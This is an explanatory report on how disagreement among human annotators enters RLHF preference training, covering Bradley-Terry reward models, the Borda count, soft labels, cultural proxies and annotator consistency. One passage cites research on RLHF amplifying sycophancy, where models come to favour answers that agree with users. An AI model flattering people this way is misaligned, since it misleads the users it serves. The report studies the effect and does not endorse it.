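# Annotator disagreement as a training signal for AI models used across cultures

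## What is annotator disagreement, and where does it enter a model's training?

Annotator disagreement occurs when people judge the same text differently. An annotator, or rater, is a person who labels, rates or compares texts so that developers can train or evaluate an AI model. For a chatbot, the texts are usually two candidate answers to the same question, and the annotator picks the better one. Developers collect many of these choices and use them to shape how the finished model talks, including how warm it sounds, how long its answers are, and whether it consoles people or gives them advice.

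Some disagreement is simply error, as when an annotator misreads the instructions or clicks the wrong button. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, separate these errors from what they call human label variation, which comes from real ambiguity in the task or from people's differing views. Better instructions can reduce the errors, but they will not make a believer and an atheist want the same answer. Perspectivism, which is gaining followers among people who build datasets, holds that differing judgments on subjective questions can all be valid and should be preserved in training.

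### One question, five annotators

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One possible answer affirms the user's faith and expresses hope that it will bring them strength. Another leaves out religion and reminds them that healing takes time.

Suppose five annotators compare these two answers. In Brazil, Ana and Bruno choose the religious answer and Carla chooses the secular one. In France, Denis chooses the religious answer and Elise the secular one. The religious answer wins by 3 votes to 2.

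Neither answer contains a mistake, and no annotator misunderstood the task. The annotators know nothing about the user, so each has to imagine one, probably someone like themselves. A developer who wants to train on these five votes has to decide how to interpret them together.

### From a choice to a score

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model that can follow requests. Next, they collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

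The disagreement enters at the second step, but the choice of candidate answers can keep it out. These answers usually come from a language model. If that model almost never writes the religious answer, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the annotators never get to choose it, and the dataset won't include Ana's preference or Carla's.

If both answers do turn up, each vote becomes a preference comparison: a record that for this prompt, a person chose this answer over that one. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer as input and returns a single number. It normally receives nothing about the annotator. To fit these numbers to the comparisons, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

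$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. The probability depends only on the gap between them. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula assigns the highest possible probability to the annotators' choices.

Chess ratings rest on much the same idea. Each player has one underlying strength, but the weaker player sometimes wins because people have good and bad days, and this happens more often the closer the two players are in strength. The formula treats answers like players. It assumes that each answer has a single level of quality, the same for everybody, and that each vote is a slightly noisy reading of which answer is better. Under that assumption, a split vote means that the two answers are about equally good.

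That description doesn't fit the grief example well. If asked again tomorrow, Elise would presumably still choose the secular answer and Ana the religious one. But the formula gives the same result for a population in which 60% of people always want the religious answer and 40% never do as for one in which everyone wavers and chooses it 60% of the time.

The formula also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody made. If 60% of people prefer the religious answer to the secular one, and 60% prefer the secular one to a third answer that just lists support groups, the formula adds the two score gaps and predicts that 69% prefer the religious answer to the list. The real percentage may be different when people have firm and opposed tastes.

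### Majority labels and soft labels

Two common ways to summarize the five votes before training are a majority label and a soft label. The majority label records only that the religious answer is better, while the soft label records each answer's share of the votes, 0.6 for the religious answer and 0.4 for the secular one.

The choice changes what the reward model learns. Write $p$ for the probability that the formula gives to the religious answer. With the majority label, the training error on this item is $-\log p$, which keeps shrinking as $p$ approaches 1. Taken by itself, this one record pushes the score gap up without limit, and only the rest of the data and the developer's decision to stop training hold it back. With the soft label the error is

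$$-0.6 \log p - 0.4 \log (1 - p)$$

and this is smallest at exactly $p = 0.6$, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.41. Push the gap any wider and the two dissenting votes start to cost more than the three winning ones gain. Storing the five votes as five separate comparisons leads to the same place, because the five errors simply add up to five times this expression.

The soft label preserves the size of the minority but not who is in it. If all three Brazilians had voted for the religious answer and both French annotators for the secular one, the soft label would still be 0.6, even though the votes would now split by nationality. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs each vote stored with an identifier for the person who cast it.

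Many datasets don't allow this choice. According to Xu and colleagues, the major public preference datasets either have one annotator per item or merge several judgments into one consensus label. With a single annotator, no disagreement is visible. The dataset records the religious answer to the grief question as better if Bruno is the annotator, and as worse if Carla is. Over thousands of similar questions, the reward model may still recover something like the 60-40 split, but nobody could tell from a single record that the question was contested.

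### From a score to a model's behavior

In the third step, the main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert stresses that the score is at best a proxy for what people want and that a model can over-optimize it, so developers penalize the model for moving too far from its starting version.

The strength of this penalty matters a lot for people in the minority. In the textbook version of the method, training ideally multiplies the model's original odds of giving answer A over answer B by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. If a model starts out giving the two grief answers equally often, and the gap is the 0.41 from the soft label, then with $\beta = 1$ it ends up giving the religious answer 60% of the time, which matches the vote. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common choice, the odds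 become about 58 to 1, and the model gives the religious answer 98% of the time.

Real training runs stop short of this ideal, so the direction of the shift matters more than the exact figure. In this example, the developer handled the labeling correctly and kept the 40% on record, but the last step still nearly removed their preference from the model, because that step trains for high scores and the religious answer scores higher. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the main model directly on the comparisons. The most common method of that kind, direct preference optimization, uses the Bradley-Terry formula and so makes the same assumption.

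### What "culture" stands for

Researchers cannot observe culture directly, so they use stand-ins for it, such as an annotator's country. Differences between Brazilian and French annotators' votes may therefore have causes other than culture.

Country is the most obvious stand-in for culture, but it can mean country of birth or country of residence, which differ for anyone who has moved abroad. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) recommends that papers on subjective language tasks report both. Language is no more precise. Portuguese is the language of Brazil, Portugal and a good part of Mozambique, and in Zhang and colleagues' survey, participants in India read their questions in Hindi or English.

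The third stand-in comes from the World Values Survey, a long-running questionnaire on values that researchers repeat in countries around the world. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found that two axes capture the main variation in its answers, and AI researchers now borrow these axes constantly:

- **Traditional versus secular-rational values.** The traditional end stresses religion and inherited beliefs. The secular-rational end stresses reason and social change.
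- **Survival versus self-expression values.** The survival end puts economic and physical security first, and the self-expression end puts individual autonomy first.

The two grief answers are at opposite ends of the first axis. If a user asks whether to leave a steady job that bores them, an answer about keeping a reliable income leans towards survival on the second axis, while one about finding work that suits them leans towards self-expression.

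Researchers place a country on these axes by averaging over the people they surveyed there, and that average is a poor guide to any one person. Zhang and colleagues showed chatbot answers from different ends of the axes to 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The two axes form four quadrants, and in all five countries a substantial share of participants landed in each quadrant. A developer who knows that Carla is Brazilian, that she speaks Portuguese, and where Brazil sits on the Inglehart-Welzel map still can't tell which answer she will pick. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two dimensions do not cover all the ways people's values vary, and they use them as a minimum that any preference dataset should be able to capture.

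### How far developers still rely on human preferences

In early 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, RLHF dominated the discussion of how to turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. Lambert, writing in September 2026, describes three methods that developers now combine. Instruction tuning teaches the model to respond in the right format by showing it examples. Preference tuning, which includes RLHF, handles style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces human judgment wherever a program can check the result, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against tests.

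Developers also use AI feedback, in which a language model takes the annotator's place and picks the better answer, often by following written principles.

None of this has made human comparisons obsolete. Lambert calls RLHF and related methods core stages that developers cannot easily do without, and notes that a large industry sells such training as a service. The human part will probably last longest for the kinds of questions this report covers, because no program can check whether a grieving person should hear about God. A language model can judge that question, but someone still has to decide whose view its answer should reflect.

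Nobody outside the companies can say what share of the judgments comes from people. The best public evidence is in the files behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies each year. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) hosts the files. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which covers Claude 4, Anthropic states that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers o3, lists data from "human trainers" among the company's sources. Neither company discloses what it uses model-generated data for, so outsiders can't work out how many judgments come from people and how many from machines. Both models date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them.

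### What developers disclose about their annotators

In most cases, AI developers disclose very little about how their data is annotated. The OpenAI file has "Not disclosed" under the sources of new human data, the instructions to workers, and the workers' pay, location and protections. Anthropic describes wellbeing standards for its crowd-work vendors in some detail, but calls further information about its data vendors proprietary and gives no pay figures. It published annotator instructions alongside older research, but the index team could not establish whether those still apply.

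*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average company earned about 41 points. On the 12 indicators about how companies acquire data, the average was 31%. Those indicators also cover web crawling and licensing, so the average is only a rough guide to how open companies are about annotators. IBM earned all 12 points and xAI, Mistral and Midjourney earned none, which suggests that companies that withhold this information are largely choosing to do so.

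Even a perfect score would not help much with the grief example. The indicator on data workers covers pay, labor protections and any country that supplies at least a quarter of the workforce. It does not cover age, religion or native language, and no indicator covers how many people judged each item or how often they disagreed. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Chalkidis, which found that the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

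Academic researchers are more open, but they report how they recruited annotators far more often than how qualified those annotators were. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on natural language processing, published between 2018 and 2025. The papers stated how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of the tasks, but mentioned any training for only 18.7% and the annotators' proficiency in the language for 24.0%. The true rates across the field may be lower, because the search favored papers that featured their annotation work prominently. Researchers may have taken steps they didn't report, but without these details a reader can't tell a considered judgment from a guess by someone who half understood the text. Reporting was not systematically better overall in papers on hate speech, humor and other subjective matters,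 where the annotator's background matters most.

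## What happens when disagreement is averaged away?

A developer who trains one reward model on the five grief votes gets one ranking of the answers, even though the annotators don't share one. Some rule has to turn their conflicting choices into that ranking. Most developers who use Bradley-Terry training never chose its rule, which is the Borda count, a voting method from the 18th century.

### Hidden context

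*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the proof. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is not part of the reward model's input. This includes the annotator's identity, as with Ana and Elise, as well as lapses of attention and the instructions the annotator was given. For example, Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset mixes comparisons in which people picked the more helpful answer with comparisons in which they judged harmlessness, and the input to a reward model trained on the mixture does not show which kind each comparison is.

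Formally, write $u(a, z)$ for the utility of answer $a$ in hidden context $z$, meaning how much a person in that context values it. The person picks $a$ over $b$ if $u(a,z)$ is larger than $u(b,z)$, and tosses a coin if the two are equal. Since $z$ is missing from the data, all that remains is the overall share of choices that go to $a$:

$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z[u(a,z) > u(b,z)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr_z[u(a,z) = u(b,z)]$$

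The reward model has to boil these shares down to one score per answer.

### The college-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks users which answers they find more helpful. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, but most users come from high-income families and would rather read about something else.

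The paper suggests that 80% of users might be high-income but doesn't put numbers on what the answers are worth to them. Suppose they are these:

| Users | Share | Answer without aid information | Answer with aid information |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| Low-income | 20% | 0 | 10 |
| Average utility | | 0.8 | 2.0 |

On average, the answer with aid information is two and a half times as valuable as the other. But the other answer wins 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39.

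If the 10 were changed to 1,000, the average utility of the aid answer would rise to 200, but the training data would stay the same. This is because a comparison records only which answer somebody preferred, not how much they cared.

### The voting rule inside the formula

With two answers, the more popular one simply wins. With more than two, the result depends on the Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it for elections. For $n$ candidate answers it is

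$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

The Borda count of an answer $a$ is the share of choices it wins against each candidate, averaged over all the candidates, where an answer scores one half against itself. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training gives $a$ a higher score than $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count.

The reason is fairly simple, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the proof. Training moves the score $r_a$ up or down until the error stops falling. That happens when

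$$\sum_{b} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}} = \sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

The left side gives the wins that the formula predicts for $a$, and the right side gives the wins $a$ actually got. If the prediction is too low, raising $r_a$ reduces the error. The left side is the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so an answer with more actual wins must end up with a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments, which predates the Bradley-Terry paper.

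Only the totals have to match, and the individual predictions can be badly off. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three answers. Answer A is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest. B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the others, who are all among those who get nothing from A. C is worth 2 to everybody. A has the highest average utility (6, against 2.8 and 2), and it also beats each of the others by 60 to 40. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these shares gives scores of about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C, so B comes out on top:

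| Comparison | Actual share choosing the first answer | Share the fitted formula predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 46% |
| A or C | 60% | 74% |
| B or C | 90% | 76% |

The formula wrongly ranks B above A because B's big win over C counts towards its total. If C is removed from the candidates, A wins. If a few paraphrases of C are added, B's lead grows. Language models produce paraphrases all the time, so, as Halpern and colleagues point out, the ranking can depend on how often the model wrote each kind of answer.

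The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly across pairs of answers, and a separate, freely adjustable score for each answer. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) restates it for equal numbers of votes per pair and warns that it may fail otherwise. Real datasets are sparse, and a real reward model computes every score with one network, so changing one score can change others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model with a simple linear scoring layer can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on the right one. The Borda count is therefore best read as the target of Bradley-Terry training, and any particular reward model may not match it.

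In a small synthetic test, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned scores closely followed the Borda count. They placed answers on a line from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an answer's utility equaled its position. From 0.8 upwards, it was either twice the position or zero, with equal probability. Average utility therefore rises steadily along the line, but the Borda count drops from about 0.89 just below 0.8 to about 0.5 at 0.9, and the learned scores dropped too.

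### When the average utility is recoverable

Averaging is harmless if the hidden context is just noise that is independent from answer to answer and has the same distribution for each. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average utility. Misclicks and moments of inattention are plausibly noise of this kind.

The college users don't fit it. Their valuations of the answer without aid information differ from that answer's average by +0.2 or −0.8, while their valuations of the other answer differ from its average by −2 or +8. These differences aren't independent either, since the users who gain most from one answer get nothing from the other.

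Outside such special cases, no algorithm can recover the average from comparisons alone. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, half the people value answer B at 3 and half at −1, so its average is 1. In another, half value it at 1 and half at −3, so its average is −1. B should win in the first population and lose in the second, but the comparisons split 50-50 in both, no matter how many are collected.

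The worst possible loss is finite, though it can still be large, if people are less consistent and those who care a lot choose more reliably than those who barely care. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) models this by giving each person an individual Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and people spot the better of two answers 73% of the time when the utilities differ by 0.1. With many candidate answers and one comparison per person, no method can then guarantee more than about a fifth of the best achievable average utility. Bradley-Terry training guarantees less, though never below about a twenty-fifth, as long as nothing holds the main model close to its starting version. Real training does hold it close, and the loss can then grow exponentially as people choose more reliably. These are worst cases, and a typical population may lose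 far less. The population behind the one-fifth limit contains a small minority who care intensely about one answer and a majority who mildly prefer anything else, roughly as in the college-aid example.

Asking each person more than one question partly solves the problem. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population. The developer needs to know that the same person made both comparisons.

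### Why annotators gain from misreporting

Under the Borda count, people can often get a better result by lying. If we add the list of support groups to the grief example as a third answer, Ana, Bruno and Denis rank the answers religious, secular, list, while Carla and Elise rank them secular, religious, list. Each annotator compares all three pairs. The religious answer gets the highest score, with 8 wins to the secular answer's 7 and the list's 0.

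Carla and Elise can move the secular answer into first place without changing their choice between the two leading answers. They only have to claim that they prefer the list to the religious answer. The religious answer then drops to 6 wins, while the secular answer stays at 7.

Other training methods have the same weakness. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed that two methods designed for annotators with diverse preferences both reward misreporting. For one of them, a single annotator who exaggerates a preference about a feature nobody cares about can, in the worst case, make the final model almost arbitrarily bad. Some methods give annotators no incentive to lie, but with $k$ annotators, any such method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average utility in the worst case. The proof relies on a classic theorem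 that any election rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

These mathematical results don't show that annotators actually lie. A crowd worker who sees a few random pairs and gets the same pay either way probably has little reason to lie, but an organized group rating a public chatbot's answers might have more.

### Where the minority disappears

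Training can lose a minority at three points, and fixing one of them leaves the other two in place.

Majority labels erase the minority's size. They also change the voting rule, because answers then rank by how many head-to-head majorities they win.

Soft labels keep the size of the disagreement, but the reward model can represent it only as a smaller gap between two scores, such as the 0.41 gap for the grief vote.

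The last step then turns small gaps into large differences in behavior, as it did with the grief vote. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out the ideal result for two answers. The trained model's odds are its starting odds multiplied by the odds of the vote raised to the power $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty. They put typical values between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the vote to the 10th power or even the 100th. For a model that starts out giving both answers equally often, this means:

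| People who prefer the answer | Score gap from soft labels | How often the model gives it, $\beta = 0.1$ | How often the model gives it, $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The bottom row is the college chatbot. At $\beta = 0.1$, it would mention the Pell Grant about once in a million answers.

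In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this "preference collapse" and attribute it partly to the starting model. Even with a perfect reward model and $\beta = 1$, the trained model matches the vote only if the starting model gave both answers equally often. Suppose it gave the religious answer to the grief question just 5% of the time. A 60% vote in favor would raise that to only about 7%, so here the majority loses out. Such imbalances seem to be common. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from two small models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, the starting model often put nearly all its probability on one of the two, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Changing the penalty brought the trained models 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's preferences.

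More recent evidence suggests that the penalty can't be the whole explanation. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that the trained models' values were more lopsided than the opinions in their training data. The effect was strong after plain fine-tuning on example answers, which involves no reward model, and when training ended with direct preference optimization. The order of the training steps also mattered, and letting the model reason before it answered reduced the effect.

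### The case for averaging

Some of the disagreement that averaging removes is probably just error. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, and that much of this is thought to be random noise. If all of it were independent error, each rater would be picking the worse answer about one time in four. A chatbot that reproduced the vote shares would then give the worse answer just as often, while the majority of five such raters would be wrong only about 10% of the time. Pushing the model towards the majority reduces error in the same way. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this may be why their method, which can reproduce vote shares exactly, performed best when they kept it well short of doing so.

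Averaging does not cancel errors that annotators share. If most people slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the average keeps that preference, and optimizing a model for the average can make the preference stronger. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the conditions under which this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

The Borda count itself can also be defended. In the three-answer case, it chose B, which nearly everyone preferred to C, over A, which 40% of people found worthless. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a tendency to favor compromise over polarizing answers, while critics of the rule call it a bias towards blandness.

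The college-aid example is persuasive partly because the intense minority wants something harmless. If a fifth of users badly wanted the chatbot to insult their neighbors and were assigned the same utility of 10, maximizing average utility would serve them too. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Their proposal, a reward model that outputs a range of scores, is meant mainly to detect where hidden context matters. The 10 is also an assumption. Nobody knows how to measure different people's utility on the same scale, and if the company asked users to rate how much they cared, anyone who wanted to get their way would have a good reason to answer 10.

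## When does disagreement reflect values, and when is it error?

Before deciding whether to average the votes, a developer needs to know why they split, and the votes alone don't show that.

### Ten causes of a split vote

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two preference datasets previously released only with combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the gap between two answers' scores served as the preference. The researchers called a pair "diverging" if annotators favored different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

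They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into four classes. The columns below add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

| Class | Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Vague prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Artistic taste | 14% | 22% |
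| Style | How technical the answer is | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal | Whether the model is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Error | Mistakes in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Some disagreements come from vague prompts. One prompt in HelpSteer2 reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which is a type of database. One answer describes itself as robust and scalable, while the other prints a command line and waits for input. Both are fair readings. Other disagreements are about style, as when a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift and the answers run to 356 and 53 words. Annotators also disagree about refusals. When a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one answer offers some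 and the other says there are none. The error class covers flaws in the answers, such as naming the wrong algorithm for a mathematical task, which some annotators miss and others forgive.

Very little of this disagreement is about values. Only the refusal class regularly involves moral questions, and it hardly appears in HelpSteer2. A developer who kept all the disagreement in HelpSteer2 to capture a range of values would mostly capture differences in how much people like long answers and bullet points. Some of these tastes may vary by culture, but the counts can't show whether they do. Disagreements over vague prompts would often disappear if the user added one more sentence to the prompt.

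Xu and colleagues conclude from these results that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of the splits, which seems too confident. The list has no category for an annotator who clicked at random, and a coder who looks for a reason will usually find one, since two answers nearly always differ in length or format. The three authors who coded the same examples agreed only moderately on the causes (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which proposes a broader taxonomy, separates systematic from random variation because a model can learn only from systematic variation.

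### What reward models and AI judges do with split votes

Reward models are about as confident on contested items as on uncontested ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one on MultiPref's majority labels and tested it on new pairs. On average, it gave the answer it scored higher a 79% chance of winning when annotators had agreed and 80% when they had diverged. Training on every individual vote lowered the figures to 67% and 66%. A reward model has to predict from the text which new items people will disagree about, but training on individual votes only made this one less confident on both kinds of item.

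AI judges, the language models that stand in for annotators, also usually picked a winner when annotators diverged. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner for 74% of the diverging pairs and 73% of the pairs with high agreement. On HelpSteer2, it did so for 57% of the diverging pairs and 65% of the pairs with high agreement.

AI judges can penalize sensible behavior. One study examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. For 21 of them, some answers complied and others refused, and the judge preferred complying every time. In six cases, a model asked what the user meant by a vague prompt, and it lost five times. These judges date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

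### When both answers are right

Two annotators can vote for different answers and both be right. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Annotators who choose different dates read the question differently but need not differ in values. A good answer could give both dates.

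The team tested the idea with 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts on local topics. Each prompt had three answers, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not, with no limit on how many they could accept. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers won majority support, so a method that keeps only the top answer would discard at least one that most of its raters accepted.

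That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more answers that a majority accepted. The participants' written reasons are stronger evidence. On a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted some practical advice, and two also accepted an answer about language and national identity because it explained where the tension came from.

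The study also shows how an ordinary comparison task can create apparent disagreement. In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one of the three answers. If the task had forced participants to pick one, two people who accepted the same two answers might have picked different ones, and the dataset would record this as disagreement.

### Does the annotator have a preference at all?

The grief example assumes that Ana and Elise would each vote the same way again tomorrow. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check this assumption before they consider how to combine votes.

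In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question, asked at different times, often correlated only weakly. Many people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes. Psychologists later found that people often form preferences on the spot, which is why a treatment described as having a "90% survival rate" attracts more support than the same treatment described as having a "10% mortality rate".

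Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types:

| Type | What lies behind the response | How to test for it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | Repeat the item later and look for big changes that nothing in the content explains | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | An opinion assembled from whatever stands out at the time | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
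| Measurement artifact | Inattention, or confusion about the task or the scale | Look for illogical ratings and vary the order of presentation | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real taste or value | Check that the response survives repetition and rewording and fits the person's other responses | Train on it |

However, annotators can each be consistent while answering different questions. If one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will pass every repeat test. Psychologists call this difference in interpretation a failure of measurement invariance.

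### The same person, a different score

The team looked for near-repeats in two existing datasets. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot answers by people from 75 countries. In PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues found similar items using embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how alike two texts are. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the same person's scores for the two items differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

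They then narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to the 44 in which the prompt, answer and model were identical, and classified those by hand. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artifacts and 1 a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

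PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the team instead compared prompts they considered equivalent except in wording. About 17% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and rated a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0.

### How far the evidence goes

The individual examples are striking, but the overall counts include many pairs that deserved different scores. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs contained identical answers. In the others, the answers differed at least slightly, and the annotator may just have liked one better. The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. The team itself judged that the two prompts differ in harmfulness in four of those pairs, which account for more than half of the 240 large gaps.

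Ghafouri and colleagues chose the 44 hand-classified cases because they were inconsistent. This excluded stable preferences, so it isn't surprising that they found only one genuine preference in the sample. They acknowledge that the exercise can't show how common non-attitudes are.

The classification also depended heavily on the item's topic. The coders classified all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, and 7 of the 8 factual questions as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a plausible preference about them. They classified none of the subjective or value-laden items this way. Only 4 of the 44 cases involved contested values. The warning that non-attitudes are a particular danger for value questions therefore rests on the older survey research, and the PRISM cases add little support.

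In PluriHarms, dropping annotators classed as inconsistent flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of the prompts. Li and colleagues measured consistency by how widely each person's ratings spread within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. But they deliberately wrote prompts that range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful annotator who distinguishes mild from severe cases could look inconsistent by this measure.

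The headline figure is also hard to reproduce. In the paper's appendix, majority votes by small panels from the more consistent half of the annotators flipped 17 of the 150 labels (11%), and panels from the less consistent half flipped 11 labels. The headline figure may come from adding these together, which gives 28 labels, or 18.7%.

The more consistent half of annotators also rated content about 13 points more harmful on average, so dropping the other half to clean up the data would teach the model a stricter idea of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

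### Could a better noise model handle it?

Existing statistical models can estimate each annotator's reliability and give less weight to erratic annotators. Some also include parameters for item difficulty. If these models can account for the inconsistency, developers may not need a new taxonomy.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the tools exist but reply that the four types need different remedies. A random score for "Hello" should be discarded, while an answer that depends on the wording calls for a better question, which adjusting the noise term can't provide. They concede that a constructed preference can still be useful. If someone picks answer A in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on that as a weak preference.

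Their other reply is that ordinary noise should cancel out, whereas the inconsistent annotators tended to call things harmless. This is less persuasive because it relies on the doubtful within-theme measure, and because a model that learns how strict each annotator is could also account for that tendency.

They also reject inattention as the explanation, because the inconsistencies persist among annotators who passed attention checks and vary with content and wording. They may be right overall, but ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting do look like an annotator clicking through without paying attention.

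Li and colleagues are more optimistic about the disagreement in the same dataset, which they interpret as a systematic result of who the annotators are. Yet annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis allowed traits to interact. Most of the variation comes from the prompts, which limits how much traits could explain, but personal taste and noise could both still account for much of the disagreement.

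### Asking again on purpose

Asking annotators to repeat a comparison gives better evidence of their consistency than finding near-repeats in the data afterwards. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but the participants should have known what they wanted because the questions were their own.

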